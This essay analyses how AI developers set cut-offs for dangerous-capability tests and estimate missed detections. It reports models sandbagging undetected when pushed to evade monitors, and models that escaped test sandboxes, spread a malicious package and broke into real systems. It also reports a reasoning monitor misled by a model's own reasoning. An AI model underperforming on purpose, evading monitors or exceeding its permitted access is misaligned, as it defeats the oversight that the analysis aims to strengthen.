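The argument fails if an attacker does not need the skill, or if the test does not reveal a skill the model has. Developers guard against the second problem by making a positive result more likely, as a lower cut-off would. Google gives its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. OpenAI counts a refusal to answer a biology question as a correct answer. These precautions may not be enough against a model that deliberately does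 badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform on tests undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. If a model did this unprompted, its low scores would not rule out danger.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google's alert thresholds have to allow for the progress that models make between full assessments. Suppose the capability threshold corresponds to a score of $T$, scores could rise by $g$ before the next assessment, and the test could understate a model's ability by $e$. The alert threshold should then be no higher than

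$$T - g - e$$

Google describes a safety margin to allow for the limits of its evaluations and of its analysis of how attackers might use a model, though it publishes no such formula. When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts examine how close it is to the capability threshold. If they cannot rule out that the model has reached that threshold, Google labels it "cannot rule out" and applies safeguards accordingly.

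The cyber results for Gemini 3 Pro, published in November 2025, show how large $g$ can be. Google's older set of tests includes 12 hard challenges, each testing a single task, such as writing an attack for a known software flaw. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of them and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, a gain of five in one generation. Gemini 3 Pro used unintended shortcuts on two of the 11, but Google's experts counted both because they thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

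This put the model above the alert threshold. Google then tested it on 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks, from finding a way in to moving through the network. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold, but kept its cyber safeguards in place.

The score of 0 out of 13 is weaker evidence than it looks. A model able to solve a fifth of all such challenges would still have about a 5% chance of failing 13 chosen at random. More importantly, Google's cyber tests are meant to show how much a model reduces the cost of a serious attack, and Google believes that even partial automation of the key skills could reduce it. A model that handled most stages of an attack and left the rest to a human could save an attacker a lot of money without completing any challenge from end to end. Google's own experts and outside testers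 also found that the model still struggled with hard tasks. Google's conclusion may well be right, but it relies heavily on their judgement as well as on the score.

The 2026 version of the framework adds "tracked capability levels", which cover significant but less severe risks that may appear at lower levels of ability. They exist for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), but not for cyberattacks. A model that reaches a tracked level needs proportionate safeguards, but only the critical levels require a formal safety case. A tracked level is therefore a second, milder condition to detect rather than an earlier cut-off for the severe one. Google defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels.

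### A recalibrated alert for weapons of mass destruction

In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a Google model that spends longer reasoning, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold, but later concluded that it had not. The later Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold.

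The newer model did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory questions, with a notable gain on problems about cloning DNA, and about equally well on virology troubleshooting. But Google had changed its alert threshold. Its revised framework of September 2025 shifted attention from ability alone to the additional harm a model could be expected to cause, and Google describes the new threshold as better calibrated to real-world harm.

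Under the cost-weighted formula, raising the cut-off is justified only if danger has become less likely or a missed case has become less costly relative to a false alarm. In the worked example, raising it by half a standard deviation is correct only if the product of the odds of danger and the cost ratio has fallen by a factor of 2.7.

Google offers some evidence about how likely danger is. Experts acting as attackers saved time with Gemini 3 Pro but got little from it that they could not find on the web. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomized laboratory trial of novices using AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it gives no probability of danger before or after the change, and it does not say how harmful either error would be. It calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Google moved the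 cut-off because it now thinks danger is less likely or because it is willing to accept more risk. Google also changed the definition of the capability threshold, which makes the two results even harder to compare.

Google can reply that it kept the safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro, so a mistake would have mattered less. It can also argue that its own analysis showed the Deep Think alert was a false alarm, and that a screening programme should learn from false alarms. The Dutch bowel screening programme raised its cut-off for a similar reason, but it had colonoscopies to show which positives were false, while Google had only further analysis by its experts.

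Google's 2026 framework makes changing the alert threshold part of the procedure. If a model reaches that threshold but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the capability threshold, Google may update the alert threshold as part of its response. It may also adjust the alert threshold if progress is so fast that the margin is no longer adequate. Some flexibility is sensible, since nobody knows where the alert threshold should be. But the margin exists in case experts misjudge how far a model is from the capability threshold, and it gives less protection if the same judgement can change it.

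### Anthropic and the burden of proof

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to apply stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic used this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3. These are meant to stop people with basic scientific training from using a model to make weapons of mass destruction, and to make the model's weights harder to steal.

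Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic also observed that deciding whether a model needs the protections takes longer as models approach the threshold, and said it might remove them later. It could still rule out the need for them in Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model of the same generation, which it found did not come close to the threshold.

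The precaution was also fairly undemanding. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that watch a conversation and block a narrow range of harmful content, at first only about biological weapons. They added moderately to computing costs and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. A lenient cut-off makes sense when a false alarm does so little harm compared with a miss, as it does for a blood service that loses only a pint of blood to each false alarm. The same rule would be much harder to follow if a positive result meant cancelling a release.

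Anthropic replaced the policy in 2026. In discussing the new version, it accepts that evaluations may not cleanly separate safe models from dangerous ones, and that a developer may have ambiguous results for a long time. The new thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones.

Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the rule Anthropic had applied to Claude Opus 4, such an unclear judgement might have triggered the next level of protection, because it hardly shows that a model is far below the threshold.

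This uncertainty also applies to later models. In July Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same protections as an earlier Opus model, after judging that it posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5. Comparing a new model with an older one is quick and often reasonable, but if Mythos 5 was a missed case, the comparison would lead Anthropic to miss Opus 5 too. In September Anthropic again found, "with some uncertainty", that a new model, Mythos 5.1, had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It kept the same biological safeguards for the public version, Claude Fable 5.1.

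### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it was still applying in September 2026, OpenAI gives automated tests "indicative thresholds", cut-off scores chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the results with other evidence. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies. Of the framework's two capability levels, "High" requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" also requires them during development.

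The High level in biology covers helping novices make known threats. The card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports four tests for this level.

| Test | Cut-off | Basis for the cut-off | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 80th percentile of 36 experts | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41% | 45% |
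| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | Most common expert answers | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48% | 63% |

GPT-6 Astra exceeded three of the four cut-offs, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. Counting refusals as correct changed the result on only one test, a set of 60 questions about tacit knowledge. The model answered 38 of them correctly and refused 16. If it had done as well on the refused questions as on the others, it would have scored 86%, so it would probably have exceeded the cut-off even without counting refusals as correct.

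If causing harm required every one of these skills, the low score on published protocols would have ruled out the High level. OpenAI did not conclude this, which suggests that it treats each test as an imperfect sign rather than a strict requirement. That is sensible, but the argument for perfect sensitivity then no longer applies, and the number of tests a model must pass before OpenAI acts becomes another cut-off.

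The numbers in the second column are based on human experts' scores, because there are no known dangerous models to test. With 12 scientists, the 80th percentile depends on the third- or fourth-best score, and a different dozen could have given a noticeably different cut-off. The choice of percentile is also odd for a rule-out test. The virology experts averaged 22%, so a model could score 30%, better than a typical expert, without setting off the indicator, even though a novice would presumably find a typical expert very helpful. In OpenAI's defence, answering written questions is easier than guiding a beginner through laboratory work, which is a reason to require a high score.

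The cut-offs for the Critical level in biology are based on even less evidence. This level covers models that could help experts create a novel threat. OpenAI uses four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, and it admits that cut-offs for the three new ones are difficult to set. It chose them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. On one test, which involves predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60. The model stayed on the safe side of all four cut-offs, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

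OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that early tests of Astra had left the company unable to rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's use as an agent. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model met the threshold.

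The decisive evidence came from tests that closely matched the feared ability. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, without offering any ideas of their own. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. There was still room for doubt, because the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and an outside tester, Irregular, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

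By November, newer models were starting above some of these thresholds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both of its new GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. Once a model is under safeguards, it is more urgent to check whether they work. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside evaluator SecureBio, reports no distinct jump in biological ability. Its most consequential finding was that an early version, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening. OpenAI corrected this before release.

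### Why a high score proves little

A test of necessary skills can give reassurance, but it cannot easily show that a model is dangerous. A model that fails a hard quiz about viruses is probably not much use to a terrorist. If it passes, a sceptic can say that making a weapon takes more than facts. If the developer then finds that the model can also work out why an experiment went wrong, the sceptic can say that a layperson would not know what to ask or could not carry out the advice. Even if the model taught novices to do simple laboratory tasks, a sceptic could still doubt that it would help them with harder ones.

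The pattern is worrying because each objection is reasonable. When a model passes a test, developers build a harder one, so a positive result tends to lead to more testing before it leads to action. Google, for example, replaced 12 nearly exhausted challenges with 13 harder ones. If models improve quickly, they could pass every existing test while the people in charge still consider the evidence too weak to justify an expensive response, such as stopping a release. One remedy is for developers and critics to agree in advance on a test demanding enough that both would accept a pass as conclusive, such as a large trial in which novices try to make a harmless virus with and without AI help.

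A high score can also mislead if the model saw the test material in training. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws in browser software, but OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

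The browser experiment shows that a realistic cyber test can provide strong evidence of danger as well as reassurance. Researchers can let a model attack their own copy of a program, and if it breaks in, a sceptic cannot argue that the test left out a necessary step. No such experiment is possible with a biological weapon, so strong evidence of danger is hardest to get in biology.

### End-state thresholds and earlier warning levels

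The way developers word their capability thresholds can make the problem worse. Many thresholds describe an end state, such as a model that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. A developer needs evidence about almost the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed such a threshold, but one missing or doubtful step is enough to conclude that it has not. Developers will therefore tend to conclude that the threshold has not been crossed, even if everyone involved is honest.

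A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the tendency could be. Suppose making a weapon has five stages, testers have an 80% chance of demonstrating a dangerous model's ability at each stage, and the results are independent. A developer that acts only when a model succeeds at all five stages will catch 33% of dangerous models, while one that acts when a model succeeds at three or more will catch 94%. If harmless models have a 30% chance of succeeding at each stage, the looser rule will also flag 16% of them, compared with 0.2% under the stricter rule.

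This is the reasoning behind a proposal for intermediate warning levels. Developers would keep the end-state thresholds as red lines, but would also commit to protective measures when a model removes particular bottlenecks before those thresholds. They would define the warning levels by measures such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help, or how often a human has to correct it. A partial result would then be a reason to act, and a developer that chose not to act would have to explain why. Google's tracked levels partly do this by attaching safeguards to lower levels of ability.

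Developers can reply, with good reason, that they applied safeguards anyway. Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Mythos 5 all had biological safeguards, although none had definitely crossed the relevant threshold. If a model that may have crossed the threshold is treated the same as one that has, wrongly judging that it has not crossed does little harm.

The reply is weaker for Mythos 5 than for Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4 received the protections designed for the threshold it might have crossed. Mythos 5 received its safeguards alongside a finding that it had reached the lower threshold. Safeguards meant to stop novices from making known weapons may not stop well-resourced attackers seeking novel ones. A voluntary precaution is also easier to withdraw than a commitment. If a competitor released a similar model without safeguards, a developer that had never declared its own model over the threshold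 could remove its safeguards without breaking any rule.

Warning levels would also have drawbacks. A developer would have to choose a cut-off for each one with no more labelled positives than it has now. Lower levels would produce more false alarms, as with the 16% in the example, and fast-improving models would soon pass them all. Warning levels would probably work best with less burdensome responses, such as extra testing or tighter access, leaving the more burdensome ones for the red lines.

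### Published cut-offs and missing error rates

OpenAI publishes numerical cut-offs for its biology tests alongside the results. Because it reuses tests from one model to the next, outsiders can know some of the cut-offs in advance. But the cut-offs for the new Critical-level tests first appeared with Astra's scores. For one test of AI research ability, which asks a model to find real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, OpenAI reported a score of 78% and said it was below the cut-off, but did not give the cut-off. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated the next Astra model High for self-improvement, and readers of the first model's card could not have known how near that rating was.

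Google reports whether a model has reached an alert threshold but does not say what score counts as reaching the cyber threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached a cyber alert threshold, and Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, so that threshold may have been 6 or lower. But Google has since revised its framework and retired some of its other cyber tests, and any threshold up to 11 would fit the result for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic explained its decision on Claude Opus 4 by comparing the model with its predecessor, and did not name a score that would have triggered the protections.

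None of these accounts gives a sensitivity or a false-positive rate for a cut-off. OpenAI says it invests in tests with "high precision and high recall" (positive predictive value and sensitivity), but it gives no figure for either, and it could not estimate precision without a prior probability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, criticizes the framework for containing hardly anything about the tests themselves and leaving readers to look for them in the system cards.

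The outcomes of past alerts are the closest thing to a public record of errors. By November 2025 Google had reported four alerts: cyber alerts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, and the weapons alert for Deep Think. It concluded each time that the model had not reached the capability threshold. A cautious cut-off with a wide margin would produce this record, but so would a follow-up that could not recognize a real threat, as with the polygraph.

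## Estimating missed detections without known dangerous models

Testing more harmless models would not help Google find out whether its alerts would catch a dangerous one, because harmless models' scores contain no information about how a dangerous model would score.

Suppose a developer tests many harmless models, whose scores average 30 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The developer sets the cut-off just above 46, which flags 5% of the harmless models. If dangerous models' scores have the same spread, the test's sensitivity depends on their average score.

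| Average score of dangerous models | Sensitivity at this cut-off |
|---|---|
| 70 | 99% |
| 60 | 91% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 40 | 26% |
| 30 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.4% |

The bottom rows might apply if the test measured the wrong skill, or if dangerous models did badly on purpose. Every row fits the data equally well. With $f_0$ for the distribution of scores among harmless models, $f_1$ for the distribution among dangerous ones and $c$ for the cut-off, the probability of the observed scores and the sensitivity are

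$$\prod_i f_0(x_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad S=\int_c^\infty f_1(x)\,dx$$

The data involve only $f_0$ and the sensitivity only $f_1$, so any sensitivity from 0 to 1 is possible.

The Youden index and the cost-weighted rule require the score distributions of both dangerous and harmless models. A cap on false positives requires only the harmless distribution, which makes it feasible for AI developers, but it limits the less harmful error. If the cap is 5%, one model in ten is dangerous, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, false alarms cause an expected 0.045 units of harm per model tested, where one unit is the harm from one false alarm. The expected harm from misses could be anywhere from 0 to 10 units, because the miss rate is unknown. A developer that uses the rule-out approach needs evidence other than harmless models' scores to support the sensitivity it assumes.

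Fault detection in factories has a similar shortage of positive examples. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, trained 14 detectors on simulated data with few faulty items. Adding healthy examples made little difference in most cases. With fewer than 20 faulty examples, detectors that ignore the labels and flag whatever looks unusual did best. Detectors that learn from labelled faults improved greatly at around 30 to 50 faulty examples. Flagging unusual models is a poor fallback for AI, because every model that advances the state of the art is unusual, whether or not it is dangerous.

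A developer may not even have a group of models known to be harmless. It would probably use older models that nobody has linked to a catastrophe, but those that nobody has fully tested or misused are unlabelled and could still be dangerous. Suppose two of 40 such models have the dangerous ability and the two highest scores. If the developer sets the cut-off just above the highest score to avoid false alarms, it will classify both as safe and record no errors.

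### Newborn screening starts from healthy babies

Newborn screening programmes have faced almost the same problem. They test a few drops of blood from a baby's heel for inherited disorders, some of which affect fewer than one baby in 100,000. A programme with 100,000 births a year might wait decades to see 30 cases of such a disorder. A laboratory can instead measure the relevant substance in healthy babies and set a provisional cut-off at, say, the 99.9th percentile. It then knows it will recall about 100 healthy babies a year, but not how many babies with the disorder it will miss.

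Biochemistry reduces the uncertainty, because when a baby lacks an enzyme, the substance it normally breaks down builds up in the blood. The laboratory therefore knows which way the reading will move and often expects a large change. Genetic or enzyme tests can then settle most positive results. Babies the programme misses may fall ill, and their doctors can report the diagnosis. Programmes also pool confirmed cases. Fifty programmes of this size would together see about 50 cases a year of a disorder that affects one baby in 100,000, which is enough to replace the provisional cut-off with one based on sick babies as well as healthy ones.

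AI developers could pool data as newborn screening programmes do, by sharing test results for the models that worried them most. The rest would be harder to copy, because those programmes learn from the babies they miss, each a tragedy for one family. Developers might discover that they had missed a dangerous model only after it had helped to kill many people. If nobody misused it, they would still not know it was dangerous.

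### Building positives on purpose

Airports that insert artificial threats into X-ray images know which images contain one, so they can count the misses. Engineers similarly test radiation monitors by moving a source of known strength past them. If a monitor sounds on all 29 passes, they can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of such passes, since a less sensitive monitor would have less than a 5% chance of sounding every time ($0.9^{29}=0.047$). To show 99% sensitivity with the same confidence, they would need 299 passes without a miss.

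The estimate applies only to threats that resemble the test source. Constructed tests suit radiation monitors because a radioactive material emits the same gamma rays whoever carries it, and engineers can add shielding to imitate a smuggler. Wheat and colleagues are more cautious about deliberately damaged products. Artificial defects must match natural ones, which can be difficult, and engineers can build only the types of defect they already know about. Suppose a test catches 95% of constructed threats, and 60% of real threats resemble them. If nothing is known about the other 40%, overall sensitivity could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

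For AI, researchers can teach a model a skill, train it to hide that skill, and give it to evaluators who do not know what it can do. A score below the cut-off is then a definite miss. OpenAI came close to this when it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors and found that the model could underperform undetected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also draws on experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but it lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

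Constructed positives can show that a test is bad more easily than they can show that it is good. A single miss proves that sensitivity is below 100%. Twenty-nine successes would be much weaker evidence for an AI test than for a radiation monitor if the 29 models were variants of one base model, because the test might catch them all for the same reason. A skill that researchers train into a model may also be easier to detect than one that emerges from general training.

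Human experts could also stand in for known dangerous models. If the 36 experts behind OpenAI's virology cut-off could help a novice make a known threat, they can serve roughly as known positives, and a cut-off at their 80th percentile flags only about a fifth of them. Flagging 95% would require a cut-off near the 5th percentile. A model may be less useful than an expert with the same score, but OpenAI would need evidence of how much less before it could treat a score below the cut-off as reassuring.

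### Laboratory trials as a reference standard

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. It randomly gave 153 novices either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks, the participants tried laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed three of these tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

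Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI group did show signs of a smaller benefit. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and a larger share reached the intermediate step in 21 of 22 cases. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

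So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have produced this apparently negative result even if AI had an effect. Its planners had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate seen without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. This chance, called power, is the trial's sensitivity. If the trial had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a negative result would multiply the odds that such an effect exists by 0.64/0.95, or 0.67. Someone who gave a doubling a 50% probability before the trial should still give it 40% afterwards. For a tripling of the odds, where power was 73%, the probability would fall from 50% to 22%.

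The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. To detect a doubling with 80% power, it would have needed at least 310 people in each group, about four times as many as it had.

The trial also did not cover every step in making a weapon. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory, so they did not have to set one up or buy materials. Even a clear success would have left some doubt about whether they could do the same on their own.

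Other trials have measured easier things. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on computer-based tasks. With AI, they beat expert baselines on several benchmarks, though the models often did better alone than with the novices. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a model that Amazon had not yet released. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

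Gupta and colleagues decided in advance what would count as material uplift. An improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and equal to at least 10% of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when they used AI to revise one. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. Amazon then changed the model and the filters around it, and a retest no longer found material uplift.

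Fixing the rule in advance is good practice because it stops a developer from moving the cut-off after seeing the result. But each condition in this rule guards mainly against false alarms and makes misses more likely. If a real effect had an independent 80% chance of passing each of the two comparisons, it would pass both only 64% of the time. Also, nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions.

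The radiological result is perhaps the closest thing to a labelled positive from these trials. In biology, the laboratory trial may have provided a labelled negative. According to METR's (2026) account of the trial, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If the models gave novices little help, that written test had raised a false alarm. This would improve the estimate of the false-positive rate, which developers already knew roughly, but leave sensitivity as uncertain as before.

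Even that negative label applies only to mid-2025 models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. It found that only 29 people in the AI group used a combination of DNA fragments and a method that could have worked in their last attempt. Twelve people assembled the DNA correctly, so as many as 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right fragments, which suggested that most had failed for lack of hands-on skill, but many of them had also requested wrong fragments.

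The models often gave bad advice on this step. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the same consequential mistakes, so a new trial might show more uplift even if novices' manual skills were no better.

The trial was also slow. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, which a large developer can afford, but four new frontier models appeared while it was running. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use on every model. This is sensible where a developer can still tighten safeguards after release, but it would be a slow way to measure sensitivity. If each trial produced one labelled positive, collecting 29 would take more than 14 years.

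### Inferring the errors from two imperfect tests

Statisticians can estimate a test's sensitivity without a reference standard by using latent-class models, which treat the true condition as hidden and infer it from the pattern of agreement between tests. The best-known version, which Hui and Walter published in 1980, uses two tests in two populations.

Let test 1 have sensitivity $S_1$ and false-positive rate $F_1$, let test 2 have $S_2$ and $F_2$, and let $\pi_k$ be the prevalence in population $k$. If the tests make errors independently, the share of population $k$ that tests positive on both is

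$$\pi_k S_1 S_2 + (1-\pi_k)F_1F_2$$

Similar equations give the share positive only on test 1 and the share positive only on test 2. The share negative on both follows from the other three, since the four sum to one. Each population therefore gives three equations, so two populations give six equations in six unknowns: two sensitivities, two false-positive rates and two prevalences.

Hui and Walter applied this method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from a school district and a sanatorium. Without having to establish who was truly infected, they estimated that the infection rate was about 3% in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium, and that each test missed about 3% of infections.

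The information comes from how often the tests agree. In a population with prevalence $\pi$, the share positive on both exceeds what chance alone would produce by

$$\pi(1-\pi)(S_1-F_1)(S_2-F_2)$$

When no positives are present, $\pi$ is zero and the excess disappears. The equations then give the two false-positive rates but again don't constrain the sensitivities. The method also requires that the two populations differ in prevalence and that each test has the same error rates in both.

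An AI developer could try it with a biology quiz and a test of laboratory planning. Suppose 10% of older models and 50% of newer ones are dangerous. The quiz flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, while the planning test flags 90% and 10%. Among the older models, the quiz flags 26%, the planning test flags 18%, and 9% are flagged by both. If the two tests' results were unrelated among these models, only 4.7% would be flagged by both.

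The percentages would be exactly the same if no model were dangerous but 10% of older models and 50% of newer ones had done better on both tests because they had seen the questions in training. The equations find a hidden group of models on which the tests tend to agree, but they cannot distinguish dangerous models from models that had seen the questions. The developer could reduce the risk of confusing the two by choosing tests that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as a quiz and a laboratory trial, though the trial would again be slow.

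There are also too few models. Hui and Walter had results for almost 1,900 people, but among 40 older models, the excess agreement in this example amounts to fewer than two models.

### Extrapolating from a few positives

A developer that did obtain some labelled positives could set the cut-off at the lowest score among them, as the mammography study did. With $n$ positives, the next one would still have a $1/(n+1)$ chance of scoring lower. In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) try to reduce the miss rate well below this with extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate floods larger than any on record. The theory describes how the most extreme values in a sample tend to thin out, which helps estimate how far beyond them the next one might fall.

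In the simplest case the method takes about $\sqrt{n}$ of the lowest-scoring positives and calculates $\beta$, the average distance by which they fall below the next one up. It then lowers the cut-off by

$$-\beta\ln(1-Q)$$

where $Q$ is a chosen confidence level. Suppose there are 100 positives, the lowest scores 30, and the ten lowest average 4 points below the eleventh. With $Q$ at 95%, the cut-off drops by 12 points to 18. If scores continue to thin out at the same rate, the chance of missing the next positive falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000, at the price of more false alarms.

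The method has to assume that scores continue to thin out at that rate, because it matters most where there are no data. Gruffaz and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are hard, and sometimes impossible, to verify in practice. The scores must not have a heavy tail, meaning that positives with very low scores must be rare exceptions. Mislabelling is also a risk, because one harmless model wrongly counted as dangerous could lower the cut-off.

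Their main datasets had between 25 and 500 positives. With three positives, an AI developer would estimate $\beta$ from a single gap between two scores, and with none it could not estimate $\beta$ at all. A dangerous model that deliberately underperformed would also violate the assumptions, since its score would depend on its goals and not on the natural spread of ability. The method could eventually replace guesswork about the size of a safety margin, but only after developers had found positives in some other way.

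### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, cyber tests seemed to have started supplying examples of known dangerous models. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cyber tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. It later found a fourth incident.

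All four incidents happened in exercises built by one outside partner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), which covers the first three, identifies the partner as Irregular. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

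These are labelled positives for one ability, breaking into some real systems without human help, and the break-ins were not just simulated. But the capability thresholds describe something more severe, such as removing the bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, and a model could break into a few organizations without being able to do that. The incidents also came to light because of a particular mistake in the set-up. Models that never had accidental internet access are unlabelled, so it would be wrong to treat them as known to be harmless when comparing them with these four.

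To count the incidents as hits or misses for a capability trigger, a developer would need each model's earlier score and the cut-off in force at the time. The evidence on whether a trigger had fired is indirect. Anthropic already released its models with cyber safeguards, which it had switched off for these tests, as is standard. It had therefore recognized that models could be dangerous in this way. But it might have added the safeguards as a precaution, without any score having crossed a cut-off, so they don't show that a trigger worked.

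The incidents are more informative about tests of how models behave. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. It acknowledges that its audits before release did not warn of misalignment this severe, although it had seen milder forms. Even if all four models count as misses, the audits' sensitivity could lie anywhere in a wide range, because an audit with a sensitivity of 53% would still miss all four about 5% of the time. Incidents that surprise a developer are also more likely to be ones its tests had missed.

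A known positive can still help researchers design a better test. In a separate exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester would have a 21% chance of seeing such actions in a single run and about a 90% chance of seeing them at least once in ten independent runs.

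Anthropic has used its own incidents in a similar way. It built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%, but only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about how far their results apply to the real world. Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied most closely. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and another set would have blocked two. With only three cases, a safeguard that catches them all could still have a true sensitivity as low as 37%, using the same 95% standard as for the radiation monitor.

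One of the failures shows how tests can share errors. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. A reviewer relying on the same reasoning could easily make the same mistake, and would then seem to confirm the monitor's result.

In an outside review for METR in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so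 they were judging its argument more than independently testing the models.

They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because safeguards or alignment training were working. This makes the sensitivity of capability tests more important, because if the tests had missed a dangerous ability, the main reason for thinking the risk low would no longer hold.

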